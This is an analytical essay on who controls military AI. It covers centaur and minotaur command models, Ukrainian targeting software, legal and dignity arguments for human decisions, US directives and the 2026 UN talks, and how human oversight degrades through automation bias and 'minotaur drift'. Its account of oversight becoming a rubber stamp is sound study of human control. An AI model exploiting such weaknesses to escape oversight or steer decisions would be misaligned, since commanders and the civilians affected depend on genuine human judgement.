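Control would shift toward the machine if the program began to rank the targets and send out missions without anyone selecting them. Ukrainian officers don't describe their newer software that way. In June 2026, Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps presented Prometheus, an artillery command system that coordinates its guns and tracks their ammunition. According to the corps' *"Prometheus" brings firepower* (2026), its chief of artillery said the system helps commanders assess the situation and decide more quickly. Sparrow would probably discount that, since he told Scharre that nobody sells AI to professionals by saying it will do the parts of the job they love and put them out of work.

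### Have robots caught up?

The minotaur prediction depends on robots remaining worse than people at physical work. If they became good at it, armies could also replace the people who carry out the AI's orders, and the AI would have no humans to direct. In Ukraine, machines have taken over much more of the fighting on land than the article anticipated. A battalion commander near Pokrovsk told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that drones made 90 per cent of his unit's hits. That is one officer's estimate for one battalion, but drones now account for much of the killing all along the front.

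"Minotaurs, Not Centaurs" says that robots cope well in the air, but it misses how much of a land battle could move there. A drone can drop a grenade into a trench without having to cross the ground in between, doing a job that used to need infantry or a gun.

Ground robots have made slower progress. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using small tracked and wheeled vehicles to carry supplies and bring back the wounded. That July the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said its drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position and its defenders without infantry. People steered these machines remotely, so the teams were centaurs on the ground, where Sparrow and Henschke thought them least likely.

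The same is true of some artillery. Loading is one of their standard examples of work that needs people, but it is easier to automate in a gun turret, which is far more orderly than a battlefield. The Government of Canada's *The 2S35 Koalitsiya-SV, Robotics and the Future of Russian Artillery Modernization* says Russian tank crews fell from four to three when a robotic autoloader replaced the loader, and predicts that the uncrewed turret of Russia's newest self-propelled howitzer will also allow smaller gun crews. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Automated Artillery Fire Control System Based on KRIP-A System* reports that Ukraine has developed automated fire control for its Bohdana howitzer, and that the gun's commander runs the system from a terminal.

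Danger also gives armies a reason to automate physical work, largely regardless of how capable the robots are. The *Inquirer* describes the first 15 miles behind the front near Pokrovsk as a kill zone, because Russian drones monitor it and some trail fibre-optic cables that nobody can jam. An army may prefer a clumsy robot to a nimble soldier there because losing the robot is more acceptable.

This doesn't refute the comparison between AI and robotics, since AI has improved enormously over the same years. People also still hold the trenches, repair the drones and carry them forward. But the claim now fits maintenance and holding ground much better than attacking, where machine command would matter most. Sparrow and Henschke suggested that a society unwilling to put soldiers under machines should invest in better robots, though they cautioned that software able to handle the confusion of a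 real battlefield might also make a better commander.

The argument from speed needs a similar qualification, because armies can also get faster by removing people who slow other people down. Ukraine now sends some satellite intelligence directly to soldiers' phones. UNITED24 Media reports that this intelligence used to go through a review in Kyiv that could take hours or days. The soldier still decides what to do with it. But if software cuts the rest of the process to 30 seconds, a human who takes two minutes to approve a strike becomes the main delay, and commanders will feel more pressure to skip the approval. Air defence is the best place to see whether they have to.

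### When advice becomes an order

A soldier has to obey a lawful order even if she thinks it unwise, and her superiors can punish her if she refuses. Ignoring advice normally carries no penalty. The authors' claim that advice will turn into orders covers several possibilities: she may follow the machine out of habit or because she reasonably believes it knows better, or the army may blame her if she doesn't follow it.

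A driver who follows her satnav at every turn has still chosen the destination and can switch the device off, so it would be odd to say that it commands her. If her employer chooses the destination, records every detour and docks her pay for each one, she makes the same turns but is under orders from her employer. Sparrow and Henschke's test, whether the human is likely to contradict the machine, gives the same result for both drivers. It therefore misses what separates advice from command, which is who sets the goal and what happens to someone who refuses.

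An army could create the second situation unintentionally. If an officer has to write a report each time she rejects a recommended target but not when she approves one, she will soon learn to approve. People wrote that rule and can change it, which is a reason to say they are in command. The authors could answer that this is little comfort to the officer, and that if the people who wrote the rule also rely on the machine's advice, there may be nobody above her who decides independently.

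They stretch the idea further by suggesting that even an "autonomous" weapon may be the head of a minotaur, with the people who load and repair it as the body. In the conversation with Scharre, Sparrow pictured these people "scurrying around serving the machine". But mechanics also refuel a bus whenever it returns to the depot, and the bus doesn't command them. If serving a machine's needs were enough, almost every military vehicle would be a minotaur, and we couldn't use the label to tell who decides.

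Nadibaidze (2024) makes a more modest claim that survives these objections. *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* counts GIS Arta among the systems that support decisions, but warns that a person's presence doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. It cites the political scientist Charli Carpenter's worry about making human decision-making "too robotic". Someone whose decisions have become robotic still has the authority to refuse but has stopped using it. An army can address this by giving people more time and better information, but these would be of little use to a soldier whose superiors punish her for refusing.

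### Should machines send people into battle?

The moral case for minotaurs is that they might save lives. The authors expect them to reduce friendly fire, and to find targets so quickly that the enemy has fewer chances to shoot. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary danger, so if a machine directs troops more safely, that is a reason to use it. A country fighting a just war also has a strong moral reason to field the force most likely to win.

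GIS Arta gives the safety argument some support. New America credits it with helping batteries fire and move within minutes, on a front where Russian guns in some places outnumbered Ukrainian ones by 20 to one. But the whole case for letting machines direct depends on how well they perform. If a machine mistakes friendly soldiers for enemies, humans who defer to it will kill them. The just-war argument also applies only to the side that deserves to win, and its opponent can buy similar software.

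One fear is that machines won't care about the people they command. An AI general might use infantry as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful robot. Sparrow and Henschke reply that good casualty figures should eventually settle the worry about wasted lives. But some people object to a machine risking human lives at all, and good casualty figures wouldn't address that objection.

The authors trace that objection partly to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends and never solely as means. Respecting people means taking account of their free will and not simply using them for one's own purposes. It is hard to see how a machine could show this respect, so soldiers under its command might become mere tools.

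Another version comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not being under anyone's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and the slave could do nothing about it. Citizens can be free under laws made through deliberation that takes account of their interests. Machines can't take part in giving and answering reasons, so their power over people may seem to be always arbitrary.

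Sparrow and Henschke think both objections have merit but also apply to human command. Generals also use soldiers for larger purposes, and soldiers consent to this when they enlist. Superiors arguably have arbitrary power over them, and military necessity can lead a commander to give orders that he couldn't justify to his soldiers by their own interests.

This answers Kant better than it answers the republicans. An officer has great power over soldiers, but military law limits it, and they can refuse an unlawful order or testify against him at a court martial. He can also explain himself. In the podcast, Sparrow and Henschke stressed that machines differ from people in this respect. Sparrow said a machine can produce something that looks like a reason, but it has no "skin in the game" and doesn't stand behind its words as a person does. If he is right, command by machines lacks something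 that command by humans usually has, so the two raise somewhat different problems. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold some human further up the chain responsible, which would restore part of what is missing.

Consent is also less simple than they suggest. A soldier who enlisted to serve under officers may not have agreed to serve under software. Armies could tell new recruits what to expect, but Sparrow asked Scharre why anyone would join up to be "fodder for the machines". Lushenko is less worried. He and Sparrow surveyed American cadets, and he reports that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they trust AI for strategic decisions (Lushenko and colleagues). Henschke pointed out in the same discussion that whether people trust a system is separate from whether it is trustworthy.

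Even if all these objections fail, the authors still feel that something is wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths, because it seems to treat machines as more important than humans. They also argue that anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to order its own side's soldiers into danger will find it hard to explain why a machine may kill enemy soldiers. People who oppose autonomous weapons out of respect for human life can't reply that an army owes reasons only to its own soldiers, since enemy soldiers are human too. The authors leave unresolved the conflict between Kant's principles and the good results that minotaurs might bring.

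### Scharre's reply

Scharre found the minotaur a "really compelling image" and agreed that machines had turned out to be better at writing essays than at making coffee. In the US Army War College conversation, he told Sparrow that he couldn't tell whether the article was recommending minotaurs or warning against them. Sparrow replied that in any given battle it will be hard not to think that the machines are better and should take over. But he said the point of winning is for humans to lead their own lives, and he worried that machine decisions might spread from the battlefield into government.

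They disagreed mainly about how much choice societies have. Scharre noted that China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, and concluded that societies can decide what to do with a technology. Sparrow thought war leaves less room for choice, because if an enemy puts AI in command and starts winning, it will be hard to object that taking orders from machines is dehumanising.

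In 2023 the evidence favoured Scharre. He said that AI made up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, despite all the talk about it, and that military services resist technologies that threaten their identity, as sailors did when steam replaced sail. Sparrow similarly recalled that hardly anyone said yes when he asked people who expected AI to outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines without room for a crew.

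Armed forces have moved faster since then. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write that the US military has embraced AI for decision support, after an Army corps showed that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said in March 2026 that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Sparrow could accept this statement and keep his prediction, since he told Scharre to look at how systems operate in practice and not at the official hierarchy.

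Both men expected the outcome to vary with the kind of fighting. Sparrow thought that robots would take over in space and that computers would probably command submarines, perhaps with one or two people on board to grease the engines and reload the torpedoes. He found it hard to imagine robots replacing infantry for a long time. Scharre used computer games to distinguish AI's speed from its choice of moves. In these games, AI controls individual units so quickly and precisely that developers have to slow it down to keep matches against humans interesting. The same systems sometimes make moves that even experts understand only much later. He could imagine armed forces welcoming the speed but hesitating to follow a "spooky and weird" plan that no officer understood, even if it would work.

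## The view that humans must decide whatever the machine's accuracy

Scharre's and Sparrow's conclusions both depend partly on how well machines perform. If software could tell a radar from a church better than any aircrew, the operator Scharre considers essential would have less to do, and Sparrow's prediction would look more likely. A third group thinks the crew should decide even then. In their view, people owe it to those they attack not to leave the decision to kill to a machine. They would accept a more accurate machine as a better adviser, but not let it decide.

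Supporters of this view include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, along with many governments and campaigners such as Human Rights Watch. They give three main reasons: the law of war leaves certain judgements to people, killing without a human decision denies the victim's dignity, and someone must be answerable for the death. Most of them also doubt that the machines are accurate, but these reasons don't depend on that doubt.

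### What the law requires of people

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as verifying the target, and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions assigns this duty to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Legal duties in general fall on states and individuals, not on machines.

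Suppose software estimates that a bomb on a command post will kill between two and six people in the flats next door. Better sensors and more data could narrow that range, but they couldn't settle whether destroying the command post is worth those deaths, because there is no common unit for comparing deaths with the disruption of a headquarters. A programmer could specify how many deaths a given military gain would justify, but would then have made the judgement months earlier, without knowing anything about this building.

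A lawful strike may still be a bad idea, because it might split a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people who provide intelligence. According to Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could carry out the strike lawfully and a policy adviser consider whether it should. Summers accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay human and to redesign oversight around them.

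The legal argument is weaker on when a person must decide. A commander who sends a drone to destroy radars in empty desert for one hour has arguably weighed the likely harm before launch. The ICRC replies in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know that can't weigh the harm to civilians. But tight limits on area, time and kinds of target would also solve much of this problem. The legal argument therefore supports human judgement before every attack, but doesn't necessarily require a human in the loop.

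### Killing without a human decision

The appeal to dignity concerns what happens to the victim. An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". According to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), UN disarmament official Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal said that some decisions must always remain with humans, above all the decision to take a life.

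It isn't obvious what the victim loses, since he is dead either way. Sparrow explored an answer in a 2016 article, "Robots and Respect", drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that we must treat even an enemy in war as a person. A soldier who aims at someone can recognise that he is about to kill a human being and decide not to, as Scharre's team did when they saw the girl in Afghanistan. If a weapon matches a shape to a pattern and fires, nobody has considered that particular person.

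Much of ordinary war also fails this test. A gun crew shelling a wood knows nothing about the people in it. Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody at least decided to attack the people in that wood. But a commander who sends a drone to kill any enemy soldier in a valley has also decided something about the people there. This seems to differ from shelling the valley only in degree, and shelling might well kill more civilians.

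Anti-personnel mines are a closer parallel, because nobody decides whether to harm the person who steps on one. Most states have banned them, though largely because soldiers and children alike can set them off and because they stay in the ground for years. But ThePrint noted in its coverage of the UN talks on autonomous weapons that several European countries have recently left the mine-ban treaty because they fear Russia.

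The dignity argument also gives no reason to object to a gun that shoots down rockets by itself, because the gun doesn't target people. This helps to explain why the UN and the ICRC don't want to ban every autonomous weapon. According to Jurist, they want to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects the operator can't predict.

### Someone to answer for the death

Sparrow's best-known argument about autonomous weapons concerns blame and predates the minotaur model. In "Killer Robots", published in 2007, he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A court could try a human pilot for a war crime if he did that, but Sparrow asked whom it could fairly try when the aircraft did it.

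The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can't predict everything it will do. The commander ordered the mission but not the bombing of those soldiers, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it seems to blame him. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but aren't fully responsible for what they do. He concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. Using the weapon would therefore be wrong, he argued, because fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

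One reply is that a commander can be guilty of recklessness, much as the owner of a dangerous dog can be. This works only if the risk was unreasonable, so it doesn't cover a careful commander who sent a well-tested weapon on a sensible mission where it killed the prisoners anyway. Critics of Sparrow would call that an accident, like a bomb that goes astray when a fin breaks. The dispute is then over whether a weapon that selects its own targets is more like a faulty bomb or a disobedient soldier.

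Lawyers haven't settled this either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* finds it unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the attack on the tank formation would be responsible if the tanks scattered before the drones arrived and the drones' actions then violated the law.

Putting a person in the loop seems to close the gap in responsibility, since whoever approved the attack can answer for it, but that person may also take blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who makes this argument about automated systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

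One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice in doing. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots did make mistakes, but accounts that dwell on those mistakes overlook that automation had taken over most of their flying and then left them with the hardest part.

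The officer with the list of forty targets could end up in the same position. If she has twenty seconds for each entry and can't see the evidence behind it, she has little chance of catching a mistake, even though her approval gives investigators a name. So answerability requires meaningful human control and not just a signature.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Army Ranger Ray Ramos describes a case in which the person who took the blame had real control. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. His information was wrong,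 but he knew the people who had given it to him and could have told them to hold fire.

### "Appropriate" judgement and "meaningful" control

The Pentagon set out American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to their use. It does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people read it that way.

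The directive's rule also covers autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without further approval, so it cannot require a person to approve every attack. The required judgement can therefore come earlier, when people design the weapon, test it, and decide where and when to use it.

"Appropriate" also sets no fixed minimum level of judgement. According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. A warship under missile attack and a drone over a city need different rules. But the same flexibility means that the appropriate amount of judgement at the moment of firing could be none.

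The Department of Defense says the directive also requires realistic testing, appropriate care by those who use the weapon, and compliance with the law of war. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before the services develop and field them. But when the 2023 version came out, a Pentagon official said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity about human judgement.

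The directive also covers only weapons, and it excludes cyber operations and mines. It presumably doesn't cover software that recommends targets but doesn't fire, even if that software strongly influences what a force attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to change this by treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

The ICRC and many states want meaningful human control instead. A British campaign group, Article 36, popularised the phrase in 2013. Supporters disagree about what it requires, and Just Security considers it as ambiguous as the American wording. Both standards vary with the circumstances, but "meaningful" implies a minimum, since a person who can't understand or influence an attack has no meaningful control over it, however urgent the situation. The ICRC makes the standard more specific by proposing to ban particular weapons and to limit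 the targets, area and duration of use for the rest.

Other wordings fall in between. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three official wordings among Australia's coalition partners. ThePrint reported that the draft UN negotiators discussed in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That phrase borrows from both sides and could satisfy either, depending on how a government reads it.

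### Promises outside a treaty

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, Kahn and colleagues report. Under one provision, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand what it can and can't do, make judgements that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so in this respect the declaration is broader than the directive. But the provision is mainly about preparing the human well, and a country could follow it and still field a weapon that no human can stop.

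The firmest promise concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, traces the thinking behind this promise to cases like that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly disbelieved a missile warning in 1983. Unlike a requirement for "appropriate" judgement, the promise puts a human in the loop. It is much easier to make than a similar promise about air defence, because a mistaken nuclear launch would be so catastrophic that almost any delay seems worthwhile.

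Still, the promise covers only the last step. Keating recounts a CNN report that, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because it supposedly carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. People made the decisions throughout, yet one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war between two nuclear powers.

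### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In August 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (quoted in The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC thought the government experts' draft was already good enough to start negotiating a treaty. Shortly before the November review conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure there would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

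The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The 128 parties instead told the experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The conference's Swiss president defended the decision as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it.

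The experts' new task goes beyond further discussion, but any large military power can still block a treaty at the end. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would probably produce clearer rules, but without the countries that are building the most advanced weapons.

US policy in 2026 emphasised faster adoption of AI. In the Pentagon's January AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. This is a wide permission, because the main US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons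 and domestic mass surveillance.

On 5 June President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), holds commanders accountable for the use of AI and requires that people be able to monitor and correct systems. But it uses the phrase "human oversight" only once, in a claim that America's competitors neglect it. The update was due by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

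Congress may write the standard into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific, Liang reports. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. These rules come close to requiring a human on the loop, and the records would make it easier to find out who was responsible for a wrongful attack. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and neither had become law by early December.

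On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It is supposed to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that calls for choosing a commander by 7 January and reaching an initial capability by October 2027. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo allows Hegseth to delegate existing powers if Congress passes no legislation.

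The mission statement in that memo is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and it doesn't mention human judgement. The directive would still apply to the command's weapons, so the omission doesn't prove that policy has changed. But large numbers of cheap drones will make it harder to assign a person to every attack.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

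One objection to this view is that it could get people killed. Suppose that out of every 100 unlawful targets that reach a final check, a human approves five and a machine two. Keeping the human in charge then means three more wrongful strikes, and it seems perverse to justify those deaths as protecting human dignity. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, partly because they don't act from fear or anger and needn't shoot first to protect themselves. Humans also overrule machines that are right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the *Vincennes* did so before shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board.

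A common reply is that machines aren't that good. Human error can also come from bad data that a machine would share, which is probably why American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran. Ramos goes further and argues that AI can't replace human judgement at all in close ground combat, because a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His argument therefore depends on what machines can do, and would fail if they were good enough.

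A better reply is that requiring a human to make the decision to kill doesn't entitle that person to ignore the machine when it advises against killing. An army could require both to agree before it attacks. In the example above, if their mistakes were independent, they would together approve about one unlawful target in 1,000, far fewer than the machine would alone. In practice the gain would be smaller because their mistakes would overlap, since both may rely on the same bad data and people tend to defer to machines. But that rule would have barred the *Vincennes* from firing while its computer identified an airliner. Ramos similarly thinks AI that flagged contradictions in his information might have changed the outcome in Khowst.

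Requiring a human decision would let more lawful targets escape and make every attack take longer. This is often acceptable for a planned strike on a building. A base under rocket fire can't accept the delay, but the weapon defending it shoots at rockets, not people, so the appeal to dignity doesn't apply.

The hard case for this view is an infantry assault in which a machine could identify the attackers faster and more reliably than the defenders can, and the defenders would die if they waited for a person to decide. Supporters of the view then have to say that preventing those deaths doesn't justify letting the machine choose whom to kill. Many people would want a human judge to convict a defendant even if software made slightly fewer mistakes, but a trial can wait, and the judge's slowness doesn't usually kill anyone. Keeping the decision human might be worth some additional deaths if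 the machine were only a little better, but if it were far better, an absolute rule would be very hard to defend to the people who would die because of it.

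## The view that neither label shows who is in control

Scharre, Sparrow and the ICRC disagree about whether humans should lead, but each needs a way to tell whether a human is leading. Another group of writers, several of whom draw on cockpits and control rooms, thinks that looking for a person with the authority to decide is a poor test. They would rather know what the person understands about the machine, how recently she has done the job herself and what her organisation has trained her to do. Two crews could have the same weapon and the same rules about who approves a shot, yet only one might really control the weapon.

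### Authority without control

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make this case in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They trace automation bias to the user's knowledge and confidence, the design of the machine, and the organisation's training and rules. They illustrate the role of design with civil aviation, where the two biggest aircraft makers have taken opposite positions on who should have final authority.

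The computer in an Airbus blocks pilot commands that would damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, whereas a Boeing warns the pilot but allows the pilot to override the warning. This puts the Boeing pilot closer to the head of a centaur than the Airbus pilot, whose computer has a veto. Both companies' aircraft have strong safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if design, training and operations all follow it consistently. If final authority mattered more than anything else, one maker's aircraft should be visibly safer by now, although the comparison is rough because airlines fly different routes with different crews.

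The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that people can have the authority to overrule a machine but lack the knowledge to do so in time. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when it calculated that the aircraft might stall. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not properly explained the change to them. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing's safety assessment assumed they would.

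Bad machine design can also lead people to stop paying attention. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press "P" to proceed. Some operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day. The errors rarely meant anything, and operators pressed "P" again when the software really failed. Six patients received overdoses and three died. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, retells the story in Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) and argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure".

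Dickerson adds that an illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight, but this is not always true. An officer who catches one bad target in ten still does some good, unless her presence makes other people careless. For example, a commander might accept a less reliable program because he expects her to catch its mistakes.

Lauren Kahn, one of the CSET authors, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that a person can properly be responsible for a machine without controlling it directly. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than he could and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual recommends that he "attempt to remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. Requiring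 him to steer would satisfy a demand for human control but put him in more danger.

A launch is an easy case, though, because it lasts a few seconds, is much the same every time, and everyone agrees on what a good one looks like. Choosing a target has none of these advantages. Kahn also points to the history of bombing, in which machines have taken over more and more of the work. In the Second World War the Norden bombsight calculated when to release a bomb. In Vietnam crews marked targets with a laser, and by the late 1990s they could enter coordinates. With the software now in development, an operator would define a set of targets and an area. Critics of autonomous weapons can accept every step except the last, because until then a person still picked the thing the bomb was supposed to hit.

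### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about factories and power stations. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what work is left for people once engineers have automated a plant. Designers tend to regard operators as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including rare and confusing emergencies. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make these remaining tasks harder.

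One reason is that operators lose skills they don't practise. When an experienced operator changes a setting, such as a temperature, she makes a few small adjustments and the process moves smoothly to the new level. A novice overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. After months of watching a computer make these adjustments, the experienced operator may have become a novice. She will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in roughly this position when their autopilot disconnected.

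An operator who has to take over from an automated system will lack a feel for what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. An air-defence operator who has let the computer sort aircraft all night will know less about them than one who has been sorting them herself, even if both have the same screen.

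People are bad at watching for faults, even though it sounds easier than taking over. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

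A person may also be unable to check the computer's decisions properly. If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person can't repeat the calculation in time, so she can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. But the engineers may have brought in the computer because her judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". A conscientious operator might redo the whole decision herself, but in one study this made the system perform worse, because operators had to do their own work and check the computer's as well.

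This argument applies to some military jobs much more than others. The half-hour limit matters to a missile crew on a quiet night, but much less to the officer with forty targets, who always has something to attend to. Checking the computer is hardest when it has all the relevant information. The F-15E crew over Kosovo could correct their coordinates because they saw a steeple that the planners apparently didn't know about. Nobody can fully specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive, so the argument weakens the case for Scharre's "essential operator" more than for his "moral agent".

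Bainbridge also suggested remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on simulators if that is too risky. They should also learn general problem-solving strategies, since unforeseen faults can't be simulated. If a failure would develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may require the most spending on training. Armed forces that buy automation to save on personnel will be tempted to spend less on it.

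### A different arrangement at each level

If no single arrangement suits every task, an army could choose a different one for each level of command. Officers usually distinguish three levels: the strategic, where leaders decide what a war is for; the operational, where large headquarters such as corps and divisions plan campaigns; and the tactical, where units fight. In their Modern War Institute article, Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox would keep humans in charge of strategy but accept that speed may justify machine direction at both lower levels.

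Strategy is different partly because speed can do harm. A force that can strike quickly gains more by moving first, which may tempt leaders to use force early. It may also win a series of engagements without anyone having worked out how the war should end. To guard against both dangers, Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox want "strategic centaurs", senior leaders who use AI to think faster but still make the decisions.

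In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Barry and Wilcox extend this into the "neocentaur", where the aim is for humans to lead the thinking at all three levels, with different tools at each. They fear "minotaur drift", in which people gradually hand authority to a machine they were supposed to oversee. A division's operations officer told them that when a staff is short of people or experience, it is often "easier to edit than create". If software drafts plans and a tired staff tidies them up, after a few months the software may be setting the direction of the division's planning, although nobody decided that it should.

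Barry and Wilcox would allow machine direction below the strategic level "only by deliberate fiat", meaning that a commander has to choose it knowingly. This is a stricter position than the first article's. They now see the greatest danger at the operational level, in division headquarters during a crisis and corps headquarters during a major war. Staffs there are close enough to the fighting to be under constant pressure, but they also have to produce original plans.

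A talented planner can take several hours to work out how much time, fuel and ammunition an infantry brigade needs to reach a distant objective. Barry and Wilcox want software that does this in seconds and is "deterministic", so that the same question always gets the same answer. They would give such tools to intelligence staff and the staff who plan artillery and air strikes. They would keep planners and supply staff away from purely generative AI that proposes whole courses of action, because they think it will suppress new ideas.

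Some of this is open to doubt. The worry about new ideas may not last, given how fast AI has improved. A deterministic program may be wrong in the same way every time. Machine-made target lists would go to the staff who plan strikes. Barry and Wilcox themselves treat Lavender, a program that Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, as a case of minotaur drift. Making it deterministic wouldn't have given anyone more time to check a name.

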